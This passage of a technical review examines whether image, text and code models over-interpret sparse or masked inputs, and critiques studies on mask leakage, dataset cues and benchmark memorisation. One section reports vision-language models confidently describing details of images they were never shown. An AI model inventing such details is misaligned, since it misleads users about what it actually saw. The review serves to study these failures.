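Some of those examples don't fit the strict meaning of "no salient features". The subset for a giant panda includes bamboo, and the subset for a pizza follows the plate and the table. These are recognisable and reasonable clues, so they are closer to the snow behind the husky than to noise. The subsets for a traffic light and a street sign consist of sky.

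Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the sufficient pixels clustered near the borders, and Carter and colleagues inferred that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. Their own checks cast doubt on this. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search also selected pixels near the edges, although the original search on the same ResNet18 had not. For ResNet20, the original search had concentrated pixels along the bottom border, but this depended on how it broke ties, and with random tie-breaking the pixels moved towards the centre. The team replies that every subset is sufficient whichever search finds it. That is true, but if two searches find different sufficient pixels in the same picture, neither map shows which pixels the network relies on.

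*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022) describes a gradient-based SIS search on a vision transformer, a different type of image network, using four ImageNet pictures and five randomly picked classes, including "gibbon" and "shovel". For every picture and class, the search found a subset of the picture that the network assigned to that class with over 90% confidence. Twenty cases is a small sample, but they show that a picture can contain a sufficient subset for a class that the network never chose for the full picture.

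### Can the mask give away the class?

If the search can find pixels in one photograph that a network confidently classifies as a gibbon, and others that it confidently classifies as a shovel, then the pixels the search keeps depend on the target class as well as the photograph. In the retraining experiment, the target class was the first network's prediction, for both the training and test pictures. A new network might therefore learn to recover that prediction from which pixels the search kept.

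This worry predates the study. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a test that removes the supposedly important pixels from a dataset and retrains a network on the rest. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network extra cues.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a simple example. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture, and someone masks the object. A new network can get the answer from the position of the gap, whatever the other pixels contain. They express the general problem as an identity:

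I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask (which records the missing pixels), x′ is the masked picture, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. On the right, the first term is what the pixel colours add once the mask is known, and the second is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The third term offsets this leak but falls to zero if the masked picture shows exactly which pixels are missing.

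Rong and colleagues filled masked CIFAR-10 pixels with a single colour, the dataset average, as Carter's team had done. A small network could then tell filled pixels from original ones almost without error. The researchers also trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without colours, and it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. The masks came from standard methods for highlighting important pixels, which were not designed to encode the class.

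Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more extreme case in L2X, which trains one network to pick pixels and another to classify from those pixels alone. On pictures of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per picture. The first network had in effect recognised the digit and signalled it by the position of the pixel. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to an evaluator trained on random masks, which carry no such signal, accuracy was 11.4%, about chance. The masks in Rong's experiment are a closer parallel to the SIS search, because L2X rewards its two networks for developing a code and the SIS search does not.

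Searching on the predicted class gives some protection against leaking the true label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) proved in *Don't be fooled* that a selection made without the true label cannot, on average, predict that label better than the full input does. But they also proved that such a selection can make the predicted class look more likely than the full input warrants. When the first network is right 95% of the time, leaking its prediction is almost as useful as leaking the true label.

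### The cross-architecture test

Carter and colleagues checked whether their subsets were specific to one type of network by training each of the three designs on subsets chosen with the other two. The table also includes results for networks trained on subsets chosen with the same design. Its second column gives the original network's accuracy on its own subsets without retraining.

| Pixels chosen with | Original network | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
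|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

All the scores are high, and the team concluded that the subsets hold a valid signal regardless of architecture. The test rules out a signal that only one architecture can use, but not leakage from the pattern of missing pixels, which any architecture can detect.

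The scores suggest leakage, because accuracy depends mostly on which network was used to choose the pixels and very little on which network was trained on them. ResNet20 scores 92.52% when trained and tested on full images, but 94.88% on the 5% of pixels chosen with ResNet18. ResNet18 drops from 95.17% on full images to 92.53% on pixels chosen with ResNet20. ResNet20 must be benefiting from the choice of pixels, since it does better with 5% of the image than with all of it. The new networks seem to reproduce the first network's predictions, including its mistakes.

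The table can't show whether the positions of the pixels or their colours convey those decisions. Colours could, because the search keeps evidence for the predicted class and discards evidence for its rivals. On ImageNet, selected pixels give higher top-1 accuracy than random ones but lower top-5 accuracy, as one would expect if the selection had removed the evidence for runner-up classes.

Carter and colleagues do not report either of two controls that would help separate these explanations. One is to train a network on the masks alone, as Rong's team did. The other is to take the network trained on random 5% subsets, whose masks reveal nothing about the class, and test it on the selected subsets.

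They do report how networks trained on the selected pixel subsets perform on full test pictures, where pixel selection can't help. Accuracy was about 21% for ResNet20 and ResNet18 and 42% for VGG16, and it fell to between 11% and 14% when training included random crops and flips. The team notes that full pictures are unfamiliar to these networks, so low scores don't prove that the subsets lack real signal. But in a similar test, networks trained on Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled pictures did well on unaltered images, and the networks trained on these subsets largely did not.

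This objection does not apply to the random subsets, because their pixels were chosen at random. The accuracies of 51.27% on CIFAR-10 and 64.53% on ImageNet therefore reflect real signal in sparse pixels that carries over to unseen pictures. It is unknown whether people could learn to use this signal, because the volunteers saw only selected subsets.

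## Benchmarks answered from cues in the dataset

In the image experiments, nobody could say which pixels a network should have used. But some text and code tasks determine what counts as evidence. For example, an argument depends on its premises, and a security flaw depends on particular lines of a program. On these tasks, researchers can directly test the second part of Li and colleagues' definition, a prediction based on an accidental link between the answer and the dataset.

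### Choosing a premise by its wording

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task has a claim, a reason, and two statements that could connect them. One statement, the warrant, makes the reason support the claim, while the other makes it support the opposite claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The warrant is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the alternative is "All other search engines redirect to Google". The model has to pick the warrant, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

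In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT on the task's 1,210 training items with 20 random seeds. The best run scored 77% on the test set, compared with about 80% for untrained people. The median run scored 71.2%, and five runs failed to learn at all. The high scores were suspicious because the task seems to need knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as how redirection relates to monopoly.

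The team looked for words that gave the answer away. A word k can help only in items where it appears in one statement but not the other. The number of such items is its applicability, αₖ. Two further measures follow, where n is the number of items in the dataset:

- **Productivity:** πₖ = (applicable items in which the statement containing k is correct) / αₖ
- **Coverage:** ξₖ = αₖ / n

With two options, a word is a useful cue if its productivity is above 0.5. The strongest single word was "not", with a productivity of 0.61 and a coverage of 0.64 over the whole dataset. Out of 100 typical items, 64 would have "not" in only one of the two statements, and that statement would be correct in about 39 of them. A model that chose the statement with "not" in those 64 items and guessed on the rest would score about 57%.

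On the test set alone, the productivity of "not" was 0.52, and the same rule would score less than 52%, so "not" can't explain BERT's result by itself. Niven and Kao also found that other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", were cues, though less productive ones, and that word pairs such as "will not" were highly productive. On the items BERT found easy, it depended less on "not" than simpler models did, which suggests that it had learned to combine cues.

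Niven and Kao then trained BERT on the two statements alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. They added these gains to the 71% and concluded that cues account for the whole 77%. This sum is weak evidence because it uses only the best of 20 runs. The median fell from 67.5% to 57.4% with the reason added, and to 50.3% with the claim added.

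Their balanced dataset is much better evidence. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that each word in the two statements appeared equally often in the correct and the incorrect one. BERT, trained on the original claims, scored 53% in its best run and 50.5% in its median run. Unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain these low scores, because the inputs were complete sentences and most of the negated claims already appeared elsewhere in the dataset. BERT's scores were close to those of a model that ignores the claim, which would score exactly 50% because it would give the same answer to both copies of each item.

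The balanced test doesn't show what BERT used in place of the argument. In the Google item, the warrant is true and the alternative is false, so a model that chose the more believable statement would also be right on the original and wrong on the copy. The statements-only result and the word counts make it more likely that BERT used cues, but they don't prove it. The experiment didn't measure confidence, and "not" is meaningful to any reader, so this is a clear shortcut but counts as overinterpretation only in the loose sense.

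Textual entailment has a similar weakness. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should depend on both sentences, yet *Robust Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation with Contrastive Pre-training and Adversarial Filtering* (2022) reports that simple classifiers given only the hypothesis can match models given both. This is probably because people wrote the hypotheses to fit a requested label, and someone asked for a contradiction may tend to use certain words. This may also help explain why input reduction could cut SNLI hypotheses to one or two words. The classifiers' success shows a fault in the dataset, but it doesn't show that a model trained on both sentences exploits that fault. Balepur and colleagues cite work on entailment which found that success on partial input does not mean a model can't do the full task.

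### Shrinking a program until the flaw is gone

Code suits this kind of test better than prose because software can check whether the evidence is still there. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tested models that label a function as vulnerable or safe. Their method shrinks a vulnerable program for as long as the model still labels it vulnerable, then checks whether the flaw remains.

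The shrinking uses delta debugging, a technique that programmers developed to find the part of a large input that makes software crash. It works as follows:

1. Split the program into chunks of tokens, and test each chunk alone and the program without each chunk.
2. If any of these smaller versions passes the test, continue with it.
3. If none passes, split the program into finer chunks and try again. Stop when no single token can go.

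A smaller version passes if it compiles, the model still classifies it as vulnerable, and it contains either the original flaw or no flaw. The last condition keeps the shrinking from introducing new bugs. The program analyser Infer then checks the final version for the original flaw. Where its result differs from the dataset's label, the team checks for the flawed lines instead.

In one example, a function copies 11 characters into space for 10. The shortened version still reserves the space, but its loop is empty and copies nothing. A network with an excellent test score labelled this version vulnerable too.

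Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a model detects, TP / (TP + FN), where TP is the number it detects and FN the number it misses. Signal-aware recall counts a detection only if the flaw survives the shrinking. If TP′ is the number of such detections, it equals TP′ / (TP + FN). The table gives ordinary recall and then signal-aware recall, in per cent, for three types of network:

| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
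|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI (synthetic) | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet (synthetic) | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
| GitHub (real projects) | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

The flaw vanished most often in artificial programs, in almost 40% of detections on s-bAbI compared with only about 15% on real code. The method may explain part of this difference, because about 12% of the real programs couldn't be shrunk and still compile, so they kept their flaws. None of the networks was a pre-trained language model.

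Suneja and colleagues treat signal-aware recall as an upper limit on how well a model has captured the real signal, because a longer search might find a smaller program without the flaw. But the score can also understate how much a model relies on the flaw. As in the restaurant example, a model might use both the flaw and some accidental cue, and if the search happens to remove the flaw first, the score won't reflect the model's use of it. A two-way classifier must also label every fragment, and one that leans towards "vulnerable" on small, unusual programs would score badly for that reason alone.

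### Functions judged without their context

Research on machine learning for vulnerability detection often gives models input that may not contain enough evidence to settle the answer. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) reports that 88% of 81 papers on the subject asked a model to judge a single function in isolation. One function in a popular dataset divides by a number it receives, so it crashes if that number is zero. This is a vulnerability only if the rest of the program can pass it a zero.

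Two security researchers examined 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. Only 151 were actually vulnerable, and the researchers needed information from outside the function to confirm every one of these. They also examined 90 functions labelled safe and could invent a context that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

To see how models could still score well, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, without the order of the words or the structure of the code. The training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared F1 scores, where F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of the model's "vulnerable" verdicts that are correct). A fair reading also needs the F1 of a classifier that calls every function vulnerable, which follows from the share of vulnerable functions in each dataset:

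| Dataset | Best published detector | Word counts | Always "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Word counts clearly provide most of the information a model needs for a high score on BigVul, but almost none of it on DiverseVul. F1 scores are not very informative on Devign, because always giving the same answer scores higher than using word counts. Accuracy is more useful there, since word counts reached 63% and the best detector 68%, while always answering "safe" would reach about 52%.

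The paper describes spurious correlations as the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good performance, while acknowledging that it did not prove the detectors use them. The first claim is too strong, because a function can contain evidence of a flaw even when a reviewer would need more context to be certain. For example, a function that never checks its divisor is more likely to cause a crash than one that does, and a human reviewer would be right to flag it. Some word counts could also reflect this kind of evidence.

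### Code changes run backwards

*ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a research paper at the FSE 2026 software engineering conference, tested whether models notice the direction of a code change. Suppose a programmer fixes a bug by replacing `use(p)` with `if (p) use(p)`, so that the program checks a pointer before using it. Reversing the change restores the bug, so a model that understands changes should judge the change and its reversal differently.

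Their dataset contains 13,432 changes to C and C++ functions, of which 3,164 are defective. They took the defective ones from changes that developers later undid, and in an audit of 100, 92 were correctly labelled. They fine-tuned CodeBERT, a relative of BERT trained on code, and Qwen2.5-7B, a larger left-to-right model, then disrupted the information about each change in four ways, which barely changed F1. When they swapped the tags for added and deleted lines at test time, CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.395 to 0.392 and Qwen2.5's from 0.354 to 0.341.

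Nam and colleagues call this "semantic blindness", but F1 is a poor basis for that conclusion. Labelling every change defective would give an F1 of about 0.38, so Qwen2.5 had little skill for the disruptions to remove, and CodeBERT had not much more. Two of the four disruptions were also applied during training, so they show only that a model can do equally well without the disrupted information.

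The area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks defective changes above clean ones, gives better evidence about CodeBERT. A random ranking would score about 0.24. CodeBERT scored 0.335 with the correct tags and almost exactly the same with the tags reversed. So it had learned something about which changes are risky that didn't depend on which lines were old and which were new. Because only the tags changed, this tests what the model relies on, not just what is sufficient for its predictions.

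### Multiple-choice options without the question

Large language models complicate these tests because they can use information from their training data to reconstruct missing input. Accuracy alone can't show whether a correct answer to an incomplete question came from a cue in the dataset, memorization of the original item, or a sensible inference that a well-informed person could also make.

Balepur and colleagues removed the questions from multiple-choice tests, leaving models only the answer options. Guessing would score 25% on the tests with four options. Six models for which they give detailed figures scored 43% to 54% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 39% to 49% on MMLU, which covers college subjects. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option usually changed the scores by only a few points. Step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of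 model and test when the question was present, but in only 15 when it was missing.

The team classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it answers. Some traces relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it looked like the "messiest" number, and these traces were more common when the model was wrong. In others, the model guessed the question and then answered its own guess. On ARC, the guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% when it answered incorrectly. This is good evidence that the model inferred the question, but remembering the item could produce the same pattern. No guess matched the original word for word, though the team doesn't rule out that the models had seen the tests in training.

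Changing the answer options can test directly for a cue. In one example, the hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the engine was replaced with a gas stove, the model incorrectly picked the glass bottle.

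When the model could see the question again, shallow cues still appeared in its traces, but usually as a sanity check after it had worked out the answer. If the traces are accurate, a cue that is enough to answer without the question may matter little when the question is present. Traces may not accurately show how a model reaches its answer, although these passed several consistency checks.

### Telling memory from prediction

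Memorised test items need a different check, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes two. The first gives the model the opening part of a problem, say 60%, and measures how often it reproduces the rest exactly. The second also gives only part of the problem, but lets the model continue freely and counts how often the correct answer appears.

Given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems. It did so for almost none of the problems published after its training data ended. Cues about the answer could not explain the exact completions, because the model had to write the missing words of the question.

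*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026), which quotes these figures, points out that even exact completion doesn't prove memory, because the end of a problem can be predictable from its beginning or from a benchmark's standard phrasing. When given 80% of a problem, models exactly completed some problems that were too new to have been in their training data. The paper therefore compares each model with models from other families, for which predictable endings should be equally easy. After this correction, a signal specific to Qwen2.5 remained and was stable across cut-off points. The paper questions how researchers should score the test but doesn't dispute that Qwen2.5 had seen the benchmark.

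### Image questions without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave models questions about pictures but left out the pictures. For three models and three benchmarks, the percentages correct without and then with images were:

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 → 61.5 | 44.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 68.8 |
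| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 → 65.5 | 49.2 → 65.9 | 37.9 → 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 → 76.0 | 49.6 → 68.0 | 44.6 → 81.0 |

All the scores without images are well above chance. The paper's figures don't fit its claim that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and its gain was also larger than its score without images on MedXpertQA-MM.

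The paper also reports that models keep 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average when the images are missing, but this figure includes lucky guesses. Random guessing on MicroVQA would get 29% of Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. On VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, random guessing would be right half the time.

The clearest evidence of cues in a dataset comes from a separate experiment in which Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights on ReXVQA, a large set of questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions, it beat the leading image-reading models and scored on average over 10% higher than radiologists. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test. It must have learned regularities in the questions, perhaps including how common each condition is. This meets the third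 condition for overinterpretation, a signal that generalises to test data, but it doesn't show that the larger models use the same signal.

Training can reward a model for neglecting images. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) compares the best possible model with the best one that ignores the image. The difference in their training loss is

L(text only) − L(full) = β

where β is the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question almost gives the answer away, β is close to zero, and learning to look at the image brings little benefit. This varied greatly between the ten domains in the study, where images raised accuracy by anything from 1.2 to 77.3 points.

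One proposed remedy is to delete every benchmark question that any tested model can answer without its image. Asadi and colleagues did this with the three models in the table and removed 77% of MicroVQA. Much of that could be luck, since three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49%. On the remaining 240 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, and the two Gemini models scored 22% and 23%. Scores this close to chance may mean the questions are hard, or that the models often kept the wrong answer they had inferred from the text. Comparing each model's individual answers with and without the image would show which.

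The models also rarely mentioned that the pictures were missing. On 200 open questions about absent pictures, they confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. This rate comes closer than a benchmark score to measuring the high confidence that defines overinterpretation, although it measures wording rather than probability. Even if a model reaches a correct answer by sensible inference, its description of an X-ray it was not given is invented.

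When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model otherwise exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark, but the instruction might also have made the model more cautious. Mentioning the dataset's name raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that models had learned something about particular benchmarks.

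### Clinical cases with facts missing

When medical facts are missing, the right response is often to say so. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) removed the patient's description from 100 MedQA exam questions, leaving only the final line and the answer options. Afrasyab then added a "not enough information" option and hinted in the prompt that it might be correct. Grok 4.3 still chose a medical answer in 10% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15%, GPT-5.5 in 17% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 20%. The study counts every such choice as an error, so these figures measure how readily the models answer and can't be compared with chance accuracy.

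On another exam set, MedMCQA, the same procedure produced medical answers 86% to 92% of the time. Afrasyab attributes this to the test, because many of its questions are short and make sense without a patient description. Deleting half of a user's message in realistic health conversations caused a similar problem, since 14 of the 33 shortened messages that Afrasyab audited could still be answered. Researchers therefore need to check that they have removed something essential before they call an answer overconfident.

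*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) added warnings to MedMCQA questions that information may be missing, without removing any facts. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. This is an even weaker test, because nothing was missing and there was no reason for its answers to change.

*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) separates cases that doctors can decide despite a missing fact from cases that they can't. In 102 of 125 errors, models filled the gap with a plausible value and treated the result as certain. This inference was unsound because the models failed to check whether other possible values would change the conclusion, but it didn't rely on a cue peculiar to the dataset.

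*MedClarify* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance by hiding one type of information at a time from each case, such as symptoms or laboratory results. The diagnostic accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell, which suggests that the model had not answered only from the wording of the questions.

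## Code search with most of the query masked

Li and colleagues masked up to 80% of the query text, saw only modest changes in search scores, and concluded that the models relied on signals that mean nothing to people. Testing for overinterpretation in code search depends on a judgement about what people can read, because no tool can check whether a masked query still describes the same code. Suneja's team, by contrast, could use a program analyser to check whether a shortened program still had its flaw.

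### Three tasks and six models

Li and colleagues chose two existing models for each of three tasks. For code search, they used CodeBERT and DeepCS. DeepCS is a neural network that turns queries and code snippets into vectors and returns the snippets closest to the query. For code summarisation, they used a transformer and an earlier network called CODE-NN. To recognise when two bug reports describe the same fault, they used HINDBR and DWEN.

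The researchers trained each model on the original data, on data with 15%, 40% or 80% of the text masked, and on sufficient input subsets (SIS). They accepted the subsets as valid if a model trained on them scored about as well as one trained on the full data. If people could not make sense of those subsets, the researchers concluded that the model overinterprets. They also ran GPT, BERT and XLNet on general language tasks.

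Only one of the six task models, CodeBERT, is a pre-trained language model (PLM), although the findings for all three tasks refer to "PLMs". *Do Deep Learning Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022), the title of a data deposit apparently from the same project, fits the six models better.

Li and colleagues posted the preprint in November 2022 and it has only one version. The journal version, *Do Pretrained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* after a revision in July 2023. It reports the same scores for code search and bug reports as the preprint, and mainly adds a description of the training. The team pre-trained every model again on masked data or on SIS, then fine-tuned it on the task, following Wettig and colleagues. This description implies that the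 models may have received complete queries during search, but the article also describes entering masked queries.

The released data aren't enough to answer this. Li and colleagues dated the third version 25 October 2022, nine months before the revision, and its instructions for reproducing the study only refer readers to public web addresses.

### What masking did to the search scores

The DeepCS results include R@k, the share of queries with a correct snippet among the first k results; P@k, the share of the first k results that are correct; and MRR, the mean reciprocal rank.

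| Measure | No masking | 15% masked | 40% masked | 80% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| R@5 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| R@10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| P@1 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| P@5 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| P@10 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| MRR | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Li and colleagues state that the model trained with 80% masking stays within 10% of the original. If they mean percentage points, two measures fall by more than that, R@5 by 13 points and R@10 by 12. If they mean 10% of the original score, all seven measures fall by more than that, and R@1 and P@5 each lose about 18%.

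The table also has a small internal error. R@1 and P@1 both measure how often the first result is correct, so they should be equal, but for the unmasked model they are 0.51 and 0.49. A discrepancy of two points matters little next to DeepCS's losses. It matters more for CodeBERT, where many of the differences are no larger than that:

| Language | No masking | 15% masked | 40% masked | 80% masked |
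|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| JavaScript | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Go | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Python | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Java | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| PHP | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

CodeBERT's average score over the six languages rises slightly, from 0.757 without masking to 0.772 at a 40% masking rate, then drops to 0.728 at 80%. At 80%, CodeBERT does worse than without masking in every language, by one to four points, which contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that it gets better as the masking rate rises. The table has no error margins, so most of the gains at lower rates could be chance.

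The drop in score at 80% masking is still small. A score of 0.82 in Python would be remarkable if the queries had lost four-fifths of their text, but much less surprising if the masking happened only in pre-training and CodeBERT then searched with complete queries.

Even if the queries were masked, random masking doesn't remove all the meaning. "Read a text file line by line" has five content words, counting "line" twice. If each word survives with probability 0.2, at least one content word survives with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A developer who saw only "file" could rule out most of a codebase. Li and colleagues assert that people can't understand a sentence once 40% of it is masked, but they report no test of this.

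Two controls would show how much of the score depends on the surviving words: masking the whole query, which should reduce the model to guessing, and running an ordinary keyword search on the same masked queries. If keyword search also kept most of its score, the surviving words would be normal evidence. Li and colleagues report neither control. They also do not report the models' confidence, so the study does not test the first condition for overinterpretation.

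### Duplicate bug reports

For bug reports, 80% masking lowered every measure by 7 to 10 points, within the stated limit of 10. HINDBR's accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.89 and its F1 from 0.87 to 0.78, while DWEN's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and its F1 from 0.78 to 0.68. Some of the reported figures can't be right, however. At 15% masking, DWEN has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.77, but F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall. Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs were duplicates. In the published example, the masking hides most of the report's description. Li and colleagues argue that what remains means nothing to people, but a developer could also compare other fields, such as the product.

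### Sufficient subsets when there is no class

SIS requires a score that stays above a threshold. For an image classifier, this is the probability of the predicted class, but a search model has no fixed classes and ranks every snippet by its similarity score with the query. Li and colleagues reuse the condition f(x_S) ≥ τ from classification without explaining what f measures in a search or giving a value for τ.

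The result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose f is the probability obtained by applying the softmax function to the similarity scores, and the correct snippet scores 5 while n other snippets score 0. Its probability is then

e⁵ / (e⁵ + n)

With 9 other snippets this is 0.94, and with 999 it is 0.13. At a threshold of 0.9, the same words would be sufficient only in the small collection. If f is instead the raw similarity to the correct snippet, the size of the collection doesn't matter, but a subset of the words could pass the threshold even though other snippets now rank higher.

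It is also unclear which snippet the search for subsets should favour. If it uses the labelled answer, the words it selects carry information about that answer, and a model trained on them may do well for this reason. This leak would be worse than the one in Carter and colleagues' image experiments, where the search used the first network's own prediction. Li and colleagues report that both code search models did nearly as well when trained on SIS as on full data, but that similarity is hard to interpret without a definition of f.

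### "Red" and "lin"

Li and colleagues give the example of the query "Read a text file line by line", which SIS reduced to the sufficient subset "red" and "lin". They argue that a person would rely on "read" and "line", and could not find the code from what is left. But "red" and "lin" are the two words they call salient, each missing one letter.

The journal version is inconsistent about whether the model relies on salient features. Li and colleagues now describe the example as showing the model's "ability to utilize the subset of salient features", then conclude in the next sentence that such models do not decide on salient features. The first description fits the example better. Overinterpretation in the loose sense requires that the remaining input not properly bear on the task, but "red" and "lin" do.

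It is also unclear how SIS could produce "red" from "read". CodeBERT probably treats "read" as a single subword token, which SIS would keep or mask whole. If so, SIS must have masked individual letters. CodeBERT would then have received either "red" or "read" with the "a" masked, which are tokenized differently.

The strict sense of overinterpretation requires that people can make nothing of the remaining text. For this, the preprint relies on a survey of five developers, each with more than five years' experience. Li and colleagues asked them four things:

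1. whether they often used tools such as code search;
2. whether such tools had ever caused errors with serious consequences;
3. whether they could understand a query after masking;
4. which code fragment the masked text "L the ON" was looking for.

All five participants often used code search, but none could understand the masked query or find the right code. On the second question, the team reports that errors can make code run incorrectly and slow development.

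This is weak evidence for a general claim about masked queries. It covers one named query, and the unmasked parts ("L", "the" and "ON") give less idea of the request than "red" and "lin" do. No developer saw the complete query for comparison, and the preprint does not give the number of fragments they had to choose from. The question about errors doesn't distinguish overinterpretation from any other fault.

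### Unreadable text can still carry meaning

Research on scrambled text shows that a model can use words that people find very hard to read. So even if the survey had shown that developers can't read "red" and "lin" either, we could not conclude that the fragments are meaningless.

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, shuffled all the letters in every word of 418 sentences from recent news questions. Their example begins "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". GPT-4 reduced the edit distance, the number of single-character changes separating the sentences from the originals, by 95%. Other models of the time did much worse, though the gap was small when the first and last letters of each word stayed in place.

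The same study has the kind of control that Li and colleagues' lacks. Cao's team asked multiple-choice questions about the news and gave the models the relevant passage in three forms: readable, scrambled, or with random letters substituted. They then calculated how much of the benefit of the readable passage survived scrambling:

(accuracy with scrambled text − accuracy with random letters) / (accuracy with readable text − accuracy with random letters)

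Subtracting the random-letter score removes correct answers that the model could give without the passage. By this measure, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the passage's benefit when every word was scrambled. On mathematical word problems, scrambling the question reduced GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2% but reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's from 52.8% to 29.9%, so whether a scrambled text is readable depends on the model.

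GPT-4 may have worked out the original words, but a model can also learn from scrambled text without doing so. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) trained three small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia: one on normal text, one on text with the inner letters of each word sorted alphabetically ("embedding" became "ebddeimng"), and one on text with all the letters sorted in every word of at least four letters. After equal training, their average scores on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694, in that order.

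With four times as much training, the model given words with their inner letters sorted reached 0.709, while the one given words with all their letters sorted stayed at 0.694. The normal model did not get the extra training, so this doesn't show that sorting inner letters is harmless. At equal training, scrambling also sharply lowered scores on judging grammar, from 0.195 to 0.106 and 0.072.

Sperduti and Moreo attribute the small average loss partly to the rarity of collisions, in which different words become the same string. "Form" and "from" collide when their inner letters are sorted, but only 1,372 of the 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus collide this way. Context usually resolves the ambiguity, and BERT preferred the right candidate 96.6% of the time when given a normal sentence with the word masked. A model that reads whole words as tokens can also learn how a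 consistently scrambled word is used, as it would with any other word.

Similarly, if masking regularly turned "read" into "red", a model trained on masked queries could learn "red" as another spelling. The comparison is limited because scrambling keeps all the letters, while masking removes most of them. Counting how many different queries in the dataset could have produced the same fragment would directly check whether the fragment keeps the query's meaning. If "red" and "lin" came only from requests to read lines, the fragment would have kept the essential meaning, even if it looked odd to a developer.

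### CLARC and code without meaningful names

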